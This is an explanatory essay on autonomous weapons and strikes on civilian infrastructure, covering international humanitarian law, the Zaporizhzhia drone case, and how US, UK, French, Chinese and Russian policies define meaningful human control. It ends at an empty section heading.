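# Autonomous weapons and strikes on civilian infrastructure: what meaningful human control would require

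## Autonomous weapons, civilian infrastructure and the law of attack

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used mines, a simple kind, for more than a century, and navies have long relied on automatic guns to shoot at missiles that arrive too fast for a sailor to aim at. A computer that costs a few hundred dollars now lets a small drone pick out a vehicle, a fuel tank or a person in a camera image, and both armies in the Russia-Ukraine war are experimenting with drones that attack what they recognise.

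An autonomous weapon could recognise civilian infrastructure such as power stations, bridges, fuel depots, waterworks and apartment blocks. A power station may supply both an army and a hospital, which makes it what lawyers call a dual-use object. The law of war allows attacks on dual-use objects in some circumstances and forbids them in others, and the circumstances can change within hours. Many states and campaigners therefore call for "meaningful human control", meaning that people keep enough understanding, judgement and power to intervene for an attack to count as their decision. Governments have argued about autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and much of the argument is about what would count as control.

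### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes how autonomous weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, weight or sound. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, a stored description such as the radar signature of a type of warship, and strikes if they match, without further human action. The user does not choose, and probably will not know, which object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. Such a weapon does not need artificial intelligence. A landmine fits the description, with a pressure plate as its sensor and a weight as its target profile.

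The Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* notes that the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons has almost the same definition. A UN expert group also adopted a text with almost the same definition in September 2026. The definition excludes several things that people often call "AI weapons".

The pilot of a remotely operated drone watches the video, finds the target and steers the drone into it or releases a bomb, however much the software helps with flying.

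A drone or missile that locks on to a target chosen by a person is hard to tell apart from an autonomous weapon. In what soldiers in Ukraine call last-mile autonomy, an operator finds a vehicle on the screen and designates it, and software holds the lock for the final seconds even if jamming cuts the radio link. Both sides do this routinely. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry ran tests in which drones had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry says a human makes the decision to use the technology. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon also excludes lock-on to a pre-defined target. But a last-mile drone and one that selects its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer, as the Hindustan Times points out, and differ only in software and in whether a person made the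 final choice, so nobody can tell which kind a drone is by watching it fly.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people, who then order the strike. It applies no force, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Reporters have described two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel, as generating and ranking targets for human approval; the Israeli military rejects that account and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, a guide to military AI, treats such software as a separate concern because people may rely too heavily on its output. If a program lists forty substations and an officer approves them all in a minute, no autonomous weapon is involved, but one could doubt how much the officer decided.

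### Three places where a person can act

Suppose an army sends a drone to attack an electrical substation. Under human approval (often called "human in the loop"), the drone's software marks a transformer in the camera image, and the drone strikes only if the operator approves. A weapon that always needs this approval does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, because the approval is a further human intervention.

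Under human veto ("human on the loop"), the operator sees the same image, but the drone strikes the transformer unless the operator stops it. The drone is an autonomous weapon with a supervisor. It strikes whether the operator agrees with the attack or cannot stop it because the radio link has failed.

Before activating the weapon, a commander can restrict the target profile to one type of object, draw a boundary on the map, set a time for the weapon to shut itself down, cap the number of strikes, or use the weapon only where civilians are absent. These limits work without a radio link, which makes them attractive where the enemy is jamming communications. But they reflect only what the commander knew at activation. If a repair crew arrives at a targeted transformer ten minutes later, the boundary does not protect them.

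Armed forces can combine these measures. For example, a ship's crew might restrict an automatic gun to objects approaching at missile speed and keep someone at the console who can switch it off.

### What armed forces use today

Most autonomous weapons now in service are defensive and have a narrow range of targets. Close-in weapon systems, such as the American Phalanx, are radar-guided guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Active protection systems similarly protect tanks from incoming rockets. The ICRC also counts mines, sensor-fused munitions (which fire when they detect a target such as a vehicle below them) and some loitering munitions (which circle over an area until a target appears) as autonomous weapons. The typical targets are missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. Armed forces mostly use these weapons where there are no civilians, or put up barriers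 to keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene.

In current practice, autonomous weapons are usually subject to both a human veto and limits set in advance, and civilian infrastructure is not among their usual targets. Mines are the exception, because armies scattered them with few limits and no supervision. The harm to civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. The ICRC also sees offensive loitering munitions, swarms and a widening range of targets putting pressure on the remaining limits.

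### Has a weapon selected infrastructure by itself?

Russia has used long-range drones against Ukraine's fixed infrastructure for years. The main type is the Geran, a Russian version of the Iranian Shahed-136. Bondar and Errera (2026) trace its development in *From Shahed to Geran*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The first models combined a satellite receiver with an inertial unit, which kept the drone near its preprogrammed route when the satellite signal was lost. Someone chose the target before launch. Because a drone of this kind does not select targets, the defence newsletter luftlage, in *Networking the Shahed*, objects to calling it a loitering munition, as is common.

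Russia has since added machine vision to these drones, largely to counter jamming, which by one Ukrainian official's account neutralises nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks. The jet-powered Geran-4, which Russia began to deploy in autumn 2026, carries a system named Susanin that compares camera images with reference images in its memory to keep the drone on its route from launch to target. Ukrainian military intelligence also found a new warhead on it for cutting through bridge structures and power line supports, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *GUR publishes data on new modification of Russian Geran-4 UAVs*. A planner still chooses the Geran-4's target. On another variant, the Geran-Siker, software tracks the target only after an operator has designated it, according to The Public's *Russia is deploying new 'Geran-Siker' drones*.

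The evidence is less clear for a Shahed that Ukrainian specialists examined in June 2025. It had a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that can run image-recognition software. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) describes the module as comparing objects in the footage with preloaded models, to enable "terminal guidance or automatic target selection". Terminal guidance could mean only lock-on, whereas automatic target selection would be autonomy. The computer shows what the drone might do, but investigators would need its software and mission settings to establish what it did.

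The case that comes closest is a drone strike in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. About six small Molniya drones flew into the city, and one exploded near a petrol station, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, gives the account of Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team. Investigators say they had the drone's software. By these accounts, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it selected its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. Air-defence officials in the city said Russia had been trying out such drones there on pumps and tanks at petrol stations, and on military recruitment centres.

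The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting. That rules out a pilot, but it fits a drone flying to set coordinates as well as one selecting its own targets. The terrain images on the unencrypted Nvidia module are equally consistent with navigation. The evidence for autonomous selection is the code, which according to the Ukrainian experts showed the kinds of object that the drone would recognise and attack. Outsiders have confirmed less than this. Reporters photographed the modules inside two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the Russian news site's digest of the investigation, notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system caused civilian deaths.

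There is one well-evidenced case of a weapon selecting a particular object at a civilian infrastructure site, and it rests on the findings of one side in the war. There is no confirmed public case of a weapon picking out a power station, a bridge or any other installation without a person first sending it to that site. According to Kramer, a person chose the petrol station at Zaporizhzhia and the software chose among the objects there. The Hindustan Times reports instead that the operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target, which would have left more of the choice to the software. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone missed because it failed to get round a building near the station. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore bad steering, which can also happen when a person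 chooses the target. But the drone had no radio link, so nobody could have called it off.

Two Ukrainian experiments are relevant to this case, though neither is known to have involved infrastructure. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a drone maker's account of a single test near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters were sent to destroy whatever they encountered and killed two Russian soldiers. The Ukrainian outlet Channel 24 reported in *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* that the maker inferred the result from a later inspection by piloted drones and published no footage. A former defence minister said in July 2026 that Ukraine's armed forces had also been testing systems that select their own targets in Crimea. As recently as June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*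 described Russian drones that struck only after operators had determined the targets.

### When an object becomes a military objective

The law of war, or international humanitarian law (IHL), applies to all these weapons whether or not a treaty mentions them. Its rules on attacks appear mainly in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, with parallel rules in customary law, which binds states through their general practice and their acceptance of that practice as law. An attacker must apply the rules in order, because an object that fails at any step may not be attacked.

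The first step is to ask whether the object is a military objective. Article 52 of the Protocol sets two conditions. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An object that fails either condition is a civilian object, and nobody may attack it.

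If a power station supplies both a city and an air-defence radar, its use contributes to military action, which satisfies the first part. If the radar then switches to its own generators, knocking out the station may give the attacker no definite advantage, in which case the second part is not satisfied. The station would look the same to a camera before and after the switch.

The four ways an object can make an effective contribution to military action differ in how long a judgement about them stays true. Warships, military radars and command bunkers are military objectives by nature and remain so. This applies even to a bunker beneath a city, although the flats above it do not share its status. The other three ways can turn an ordinary object into a military objective. A hill can qualify by location if holding it gives an army command of a road. A bridge that enemy troops are about to cross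 qualifies by purpose, which means intended future use, so the attacker needs to know what the enemy intends. A hotel qualifies by use while troops sleep in it. The ICRC's guide applies the same test to technology companies, whose premises and services are civilian on the face of it but can lose protection if a warring party uses them for military action.

An autonomous weapon's target profile can describe how a transformer looks, but it cannot easily describe whom the transformer supplies on a given afternoon, or what an enemy commander plans to do with a bridge. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, where similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could also trigger it. The ICRC considers it difficult, if not impossible, to ensure that such a weapon will hit only military objectives unless its targets are military objectives by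 nature, and it wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to those targets. The problem is smaller for infrastructure than for trucks because a bridge stays where it is, so a planner can study it before launch, though how long the planner's conclusion remains valid is disputed.

Under Article 52(3), if an attacker doubts whether a place of worship, house, school or other object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. An apartment block in which soldiers might be living stays a civilian object until the attacker has enough information to conclude otherwise. A recognition score of 90 per cent that the object is an apartment block would not resolve that doubt, because the doubt is about how the building is being used.

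### Proportionality and precautions

Even when the target is a genuine military objective, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "excessive". The person responsible makes this comparison before the attack, based on what is foreseeable at that point. The actual harm, whether greater or less than expected, does not by itself determine whether the strike was lawful.

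Most of the harm from an attack on infrastructure may occur far from the explosion. When a power station stops, water pumps and hospital equipment may stop too. Lawyers call such indirect harm reverberating effects, and in the ICRC's view it counts, however distant in time or place, if the attack causes it and it was reasonably foreseeable. This harm is especially hard to weigh when a weapon selects among several objects. Two substations can match the same target profile while one supplies a hospital and the other a shut-down factory. The user who activates the weapon does not know which it will strike, so the ICRC argues that the user must be satisfied that a strike on either would be lawful.

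States disagree about how much military advantage an attacker may count in the proportionality assessment. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States are among those that consider the advantage from the attack as a whole rather than from its separate parts. The ICRC accepts this for concerted strikes within a finite attack, and gives the example of loitering weapons that destroy several radars as part of one assault on an air-defence system. It would not let an attacker combine the advantages of strikes that have no such connection. If an attacker struck ten substations in a power grid, the question would be whether they all fed one military system.

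Article 57 of the Protocol adds precautions, which apply even to attacks that pass both earlier tests. Anyone planning an attack, or deciding whether to launch it, must:

- check by every feasible means that the target is a military objective;
- choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it;
- refrain from an attack that they expect to be disproportionate, and cancel or suspend one if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive;
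- give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit;
- where several objectives offer a similar military advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least.

The last of these is clearly relevant to a grid, where cutting one line to a base may help the attacker as much as destroying the power plant. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations, so the duties are demanding but not absolute. They fall on people, and the ICRC holds that although machines can carry out technical tasks, a human must judge whether the attack is lawful and answer for that judgement. It adds that if another available weapon would let a person intervene and thereby reduce civilian harm, the duty of precaution may require the attacker to use that weapon instead. One of the main disputes is whether a person can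 complete target verification before launch or must be able to check again later.

### Objects with special protection

Article 54 of the Protocol gives further protection to objects indispensable to the survival of the civilian population, such as food, crops, livestock, drinking-water installations and irrigation works. No party may attack or destroy them, or make them useless, in order to deny civilians their value as sustenance. The list is open, so a power station that drives a city's water pumps could arguably qualify, though electricity is not named. The protection lapses if the enemy uses the object solely to sustain its armed forces or otherwise in direct support of military action. In the second case, the attacker still may not do anything expected to starve the population or force it to move.

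Article 56 covers dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. Even where one of these is a military objective, nobody may attack it if the attack could release dangerous forces, such as floodwater or radiation, and cause severe civilian losses. The same applies to other military objectives at or near the site. The exceptions are narrow. A nuclear power station loses its special protection only if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. Article 56 does not cover coal and gas plants, oil refineries or petrol stations, so only the general rules apply to attacks on them.

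A planner could code part of Article 56 into a weapon as a map of places it must never strike. The exceptions are harder to code, because no sensor can detect whether an attack is the only feasible option.

### States outside the Protocol

Additional Protocol I had 175 parties in June 2025, including Russia, Ukraine and China. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, the states that have not joined include the United States, Iran and Pakistan, which signed in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey, which never signed.

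States that have not joined the Protocol are still bound by customary law, and most of the steps above have a customary counterpart. The ICRC's study of custom includes the definition of a military objective, the ban on attacking civilian objects, proportionality, the precautions and the protection of objects indispensable to survival. Custom differs most from the Protocol on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, where the study finds a duty to take "particular care" to avoid releasing dangerous forces. That duty is much weaker than Article 56. For cases of doubt, the ICRC's position paper describes a general duty to assess whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack, but it attributes the presumption of civilian status to the Protocol. An American or Israeli officer considering a strike on an ordinary power station therefore faces much the same test as a French officer,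 but the rules for a strike on a dam can differ.

### The 2024 arrest warrants

The International Criminal Court has applied this body of law to attacks on an electricity grid. In March 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range aviation, and Viktor Sokolov, who commanded its Black Sea Fleet. In June 2024 they issued warrants for Sergei Shoigu, defence minister at the time of the strikes, and Valery Gerasimov, chief of the general staff. The warrants concern missile strikes on Ukrainian power plants and substations between October 2022 and March 2023. They allege the war crimes of directing attacks at civilian objects and causing clearly excessive incidental harm, and the crime against humanity of inhumane acts. A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. Russia rejects the court's jurisdiction.

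The judges first found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were directed against civilian objects. They then held that, even for installations that might have qualified as military objectives at the time, the expected civilian harm would have been clearly excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. A substation's dual use therefore did not by itself make it lawful to attack.

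People ordered these strikes, and the case against the four men depends on what they intended and knew. The first war crime requires an intention to attack civilian objects, and the second requires launching an attack while knowing that the harm would be clearly excessive. If a weapon had selected the substations after launch, a prosecutor would have to prove that intention or knowledge in someone who did not know, when activating it, which substation it would strike.

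## What military policies mean by human control

When nobody knows in advance which substation a weapon will hit, it matters what the person activating it is supposed to know. Military policies could specify this, but most instead commit to human control, judgement or involvement in terms loose enough to cover quite different practices. "Meaningful human control", the most demanding phrase in common use, originated as a criticism of one such commitment.

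### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister told Parliament that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. The next month, *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* argued that this promise meant little until the government defined control. The paper came from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the article of Additional Protocol I on legal reviews of new weapons. In a sense, even someone who switches on a weapon and leaves it alone for a week controls it. Article 36 asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks.

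In a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out what makes human control "meaningful". They started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not meaningfully control the weapon. They concluded that control requires predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, human judgement and the possibility of intervention while it can still make a difference, and someone who is accountable. Under the second premise, human approval alone is not enough. An officer who approves strikes on forty substations in a minute would not have meaningful control over them.

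Article 36's call for human control over "individual" attacks did not require a person to approve every explosion, since one attack can include several strikes. But Roff and Moyes warned against letting a single attack cover so much ground or last so long that the commander's judgement no longer affects what the weapon hits.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre gave a more permissive reading in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Scharre had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and Horowitz later ran the office in charge of it. On their account, people have meaningful control if they make an informed and conscious decision to use the weapon, have enough information to know that the use is lawful, and are trained to use a properly designed and tested weapon. They do not have to be able to intervene after launch. Horowitz and Scharre wanted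 a standard that ordinary homing missiles, in lawful use for decades, would meet.

Within three years, "meaningful human control" had acquired two meanings, which lead to different judgments about the drone with no antenna. Roff and Moyes would ask why nobody could call it off, while Horowitz and Scharre would be satisfied if the person who sent it knew what it would do.

### Tracking and tracing

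In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define control rather than say where to put it. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control their actions if the process behind those actions responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions for a system made up of machines and the people who design and use them.

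The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. In practice, this means asking what the system would do if the facts were different. Suppose a commander wants to cut power to an air-defence radar that runs off a city power station. The reason for the strike is the radar's dependence on the station, and the main reason against it is the hospital on the same supply. If the radar switches to its own generators, a system that tracks these reasons would not strike, but a drone that identifies its target by the shape of a transformer would, unless someone in the wider system learns of the switch and can still stop it.

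An operator in the loop does not guarantee tracking. If the operator sees only a camera image of a transformer, the strike goes ahead whether or not the radar still needs the station. A weapon with no operator might do better on this point if it carried a receiver and attacked only while the radar was both transmitting and drawing power from the grid. Transmissions are easy to detect from the air, but it is hard to tell from there whether the radar is using grid power.

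The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand both what the system can do, including the effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. An engineer may know that the drone's software confuses transformers with the cooling plant on a hospital roof, but not know that anyone is sending the drone to this city. The commander may know the city well but trust the software without knowing about this flaw. Together they know enough, but neither of them meets the condition. Training the commander or giving the engineer a part in the mission would fix this.

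This is probably the most useful analysis of the phrase, because it shows how a strike can go wrong with a person present or go right with nobody watching. It is much less useful as a rule for an army. Tracking requires a system to respond to the "relevant" reasons, and people arguing over a strike on a power station usually disagree about which reasons those are and how much weight each deserves. The analysis also sets no limit on how many facts a system can miss, which a weapons inspector would need because every real system misses some.

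### Control before the trigger

In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argued that the debate had focused on the link between one operator and one weapon, while in practice armed forces spread control over a long process and many people. NATO's targeting cycle, for example, has six phases: a commander sets objectives; staff develop targets that would serve them; specialists work out which weapon would have the desired effect and what harm it might do nearby; the commander decides and assigns forces; a unit plans and flies the mission; and analysts assess the result.

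For a planned attack on a power station, people do most of the thinking in the first four phases. Engineers may study which transformer hall feeds the military load, and lawyers review the file. The pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb may never see the building, and mostly checks that the coordinates are right and nothing has changed. Ekelhof argues that someone who looks for human control only in the cockpit will find very little of it, even in a strike that nobody would call autonomous.

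Ekelhof's account weakens any proposal that treats the final decision to fire as the whole of control. But the process it describes works because the planners study the specific object that the bomb will hit. When an autonomous weapon chooses among several substations, the planners have to study all of them or assess substations only as a type. The weapon then chooses its target after the planners have finished, in a step that none of them has seen. Spreading control across many people also makes responsibility harder to trace, since each person can sincerely believe that someone else checked whether the hospital had a second power supply.

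Military policies have to specify which parts of this process require a person. The American policy is by far the most detailed of those made public.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced a version of November 2012. Its central rule requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" by commanders and operators. The Department deliberately left the word "control" out of this rule. In a white paper of August 2018, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon, setting and function. It added that people can exercise this judgement without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it and by determining that the use will be lawful.

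The directive therefore does not require anyone to approve each strike. It allows for weapons that select their own targets and sets out how they can be approved. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the policy, and it does not appear in the 2023 text either. Horowitz, presenting that text to reporters, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

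The directive requires the weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". A drone out of radio contact can therefore comply by ending the engagement on its own. Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions. AI in weapons must also meet the department's ethical principles. One of these calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour, but it does not specify that a person must do the disengaging.

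### The senior review and its exemptions

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They must verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgement, that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for risks to non-targets, that testers have tried it under realistic conditions against an adversary trying to defeat it, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the algorithms, intended targets or intended surroundings requires a new review, so a weapon approved for attacking radars in a desert would need another review before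 it could be used against transformers in a city.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend manned bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects such as missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that similarly defend drones and other uncrewed craft;
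- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (jamming, for example) to objects.

An offensive weapon that selects and attacks power stations on its own fits none of these, so it would need both approvals. The classification is less clear for a drone that carries a target profile for transformers, flies with no radio link, and may strike only inside one substation for one hour. The directive defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and excludes a general class or type of target. If the operator selects the six transformers at that substation, they look like a discrete group, and the drone is arguably semi-autonomous and exempt. If the order covers any transformer within ten kilometres, the same drone is an autonomous weapon and needs the review. The petrol-station strike in Zaporizhzhia would be hard to classify because accounts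 of it differ. In one account, the operators chose the station, whose tanks might count as a selected group. In the other, they chose only an area, and the drone selected its own target.

A weapon that disabled a substation's electronics with a burst of microwaves could be non-kinetic and, at the substation, non-lethal, though people might die in a hospital that lost power. Whether the fourth exemption would cover it may depend on how the department reads "non-lethal". The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons, so an autonomous program that shut down a grid would not need this review.

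The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if the need is urgent. Weapons must still be designed to allow appropriate human judgement, and Congress has since required the department to notify it of any waiver.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the review is because the Pentagon does not disclose which weapons have been through it. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that as of 2019 no weapon was known to have gone through the review process in the 2012 version of the directive, and an official told campaigners in January 2023 that he could not comment on individual systems. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that a spokesperson gave the same answer that September. Congress now requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, up to 2029, but the report goes to the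 defence committees. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a reviewer has ever found a level of human judgement inappropriate, and without such an example there is no public minimum for what counts as "appropriate".

A Government Accountability Office report of October 2026 gives indirect evidence of how policy reaches engineers. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten military AI projects, some of them weapons. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. The tenets also come from a memo,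 which is weaker than a directive. Still, the office that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordering the secretary of war to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. (The defence department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.)

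The department had not published an updated directive by early December, three months after the deadline, so the January 2023 version is still the latest available to the public. The department could have issued an update without publishing it, in which case outsiders would not know what changed. By law, it must notify the congressional defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, but the committees need not make this information public.

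The memorandum only hints at how the directive should change. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and it asks that weapons respect the chain of command. Its instruction on the directive does not mention human judgement. Elsewhere it requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor how a system operates and what results, and can "take corrective action as needed". On a strict reading, this demands more than the directive does, because nobody can monitor a drone that has no radio link. On a loose reading, a unit could comply by examining the wreckage and correcting the software before the next launch. A law firm's summary on Mondaq said the update could radically change the American approach, but the text is also consistent with very little change.

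Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the Pentagon within weeks to question the pace. He asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets from hitting American troops. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, and that an ally could then withdraw access to its bases. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) again noted that the department discloses little about how it applies the directive. Congress has also taken up its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

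The main proposals from outside government concern how to define autonomous weapons. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, want the definition to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, as well as the munition that carries out the strike. They worry that analysts still picture a drone, while the choice of target is moving into programs that combine sensor feeds and assign targets to hundreds of drones at once. If such a program assigned one substation to each of forty drones, a reviewer who looked only at the drones might find nothing autonomous, because each would be flying to a target it had been given. Their definition would require review of the program itself, but would exclude software that only proposes the forty substations to an officer, which would count as a decision-support system. They still want the United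 States to experiment with autonomy now, since Russia already does so in combat. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to tighten the existing terms.

The Pentagon is reorganising without waiting for the new text. It plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, which should start operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

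### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Directive 3000.09 mainly governs what the department builds and fields. The separate doctrine on joint targeting sets out how American forces decide what to attack, and it is closer to the process Ekelhof described. The Pentagon approved a revision of that doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg reporters read the revision, and NDTV carried their account that June.

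A new chapter on the future contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If those actions are strikes, this would replace human approval with a human veto. They might instead be smaller actions, such as sending a surveillance drone to take a second look at a building. But the chapter also says that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", which seems to go beyond surveillance.

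Asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The reply and the chapter can both be true, because the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. But the reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because it lets the department decide which decisions count as "critical" and doesn't commit anyone to keeping the current practice.

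Another official, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, said that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The statement suggests that American policy requires human approval, but it never has. The directive exempts from senior review several kinds of weapon that fire unless an operator stops them, and it also allows approval of weapons that no operator supervises.

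The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, keeps commanders responsible for effects and for compliance with the law of war, and adds material on reducing civilian harm. It says AI-enhanced decisions need unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Some targeting experts hope that more software would help verify targets, for instance by comparing a proposed target with public maps and flagging a mismatch for a person to check. That would increase human control under almost any definition, because the person would know more when deciding.

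### Britain, France, China and Russia

Britain no longer repeats its minister's 2013 promise in the same words. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. The drone confined to one substation for one hour could satisfy the second option if those limits are appropriate for a substation. Under the policy, the people planning the operation decide whether they are. Article 36 now has an answer to its original question about what the government means by control, but it is not the answer the group wanted.

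In 2021, France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined as weapons that could change their rules of operation beyond the framework set by commanders. It accepted "partially autonomous" weapons that identify and engage targets within limits of time, space and mission. Many of these would count as autonomous weapons under US Directive 3000.09, so a French official who opposes fully autonomous weapons and an American official who does not oppose autonomous weapons could both accept the same drone.

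China's policy is stricter than the American and British ones about people being able to stop a weapon, but much looser about which weapons it rules out. A working paper China submitted to the UN talks in 2022 divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be terminated once started, kills indiscriminately, and evolves by itself beyond human expectations. Very few weapons that a military would want have all five features. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but stays under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. Neither the American nor the British policy demands that of every weapon. The substation drone has no radio, so people cannot suspend it and it is not acceptable. But it does not evolve and need not be indiscriminate, so it is not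 unacceptable either. The weapons most likely to attack infrastructure under jamming therefore fall into neither category.

Russia accepts that humans should retain control but objects to anyone else defining what that means. In its submissions to the same talks, it describes direct control by an operator as one method among several, alongside reliable design and limits on where and how long a weapon operates, and says each state should choose among them. On that view, the drones in Zaporizhzhia would have been under human control if the Russian armed forces judged that flying them to a chosen petrol station was sufficient control.

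None of these policies requires a person to approve every strike. They differ on whether a person must be able to stop the weapon. Only the Chinese text makes that ability a general requirement, and it is a diplomatic paper rather than an order to China's own forces.

### Judgement, control or command

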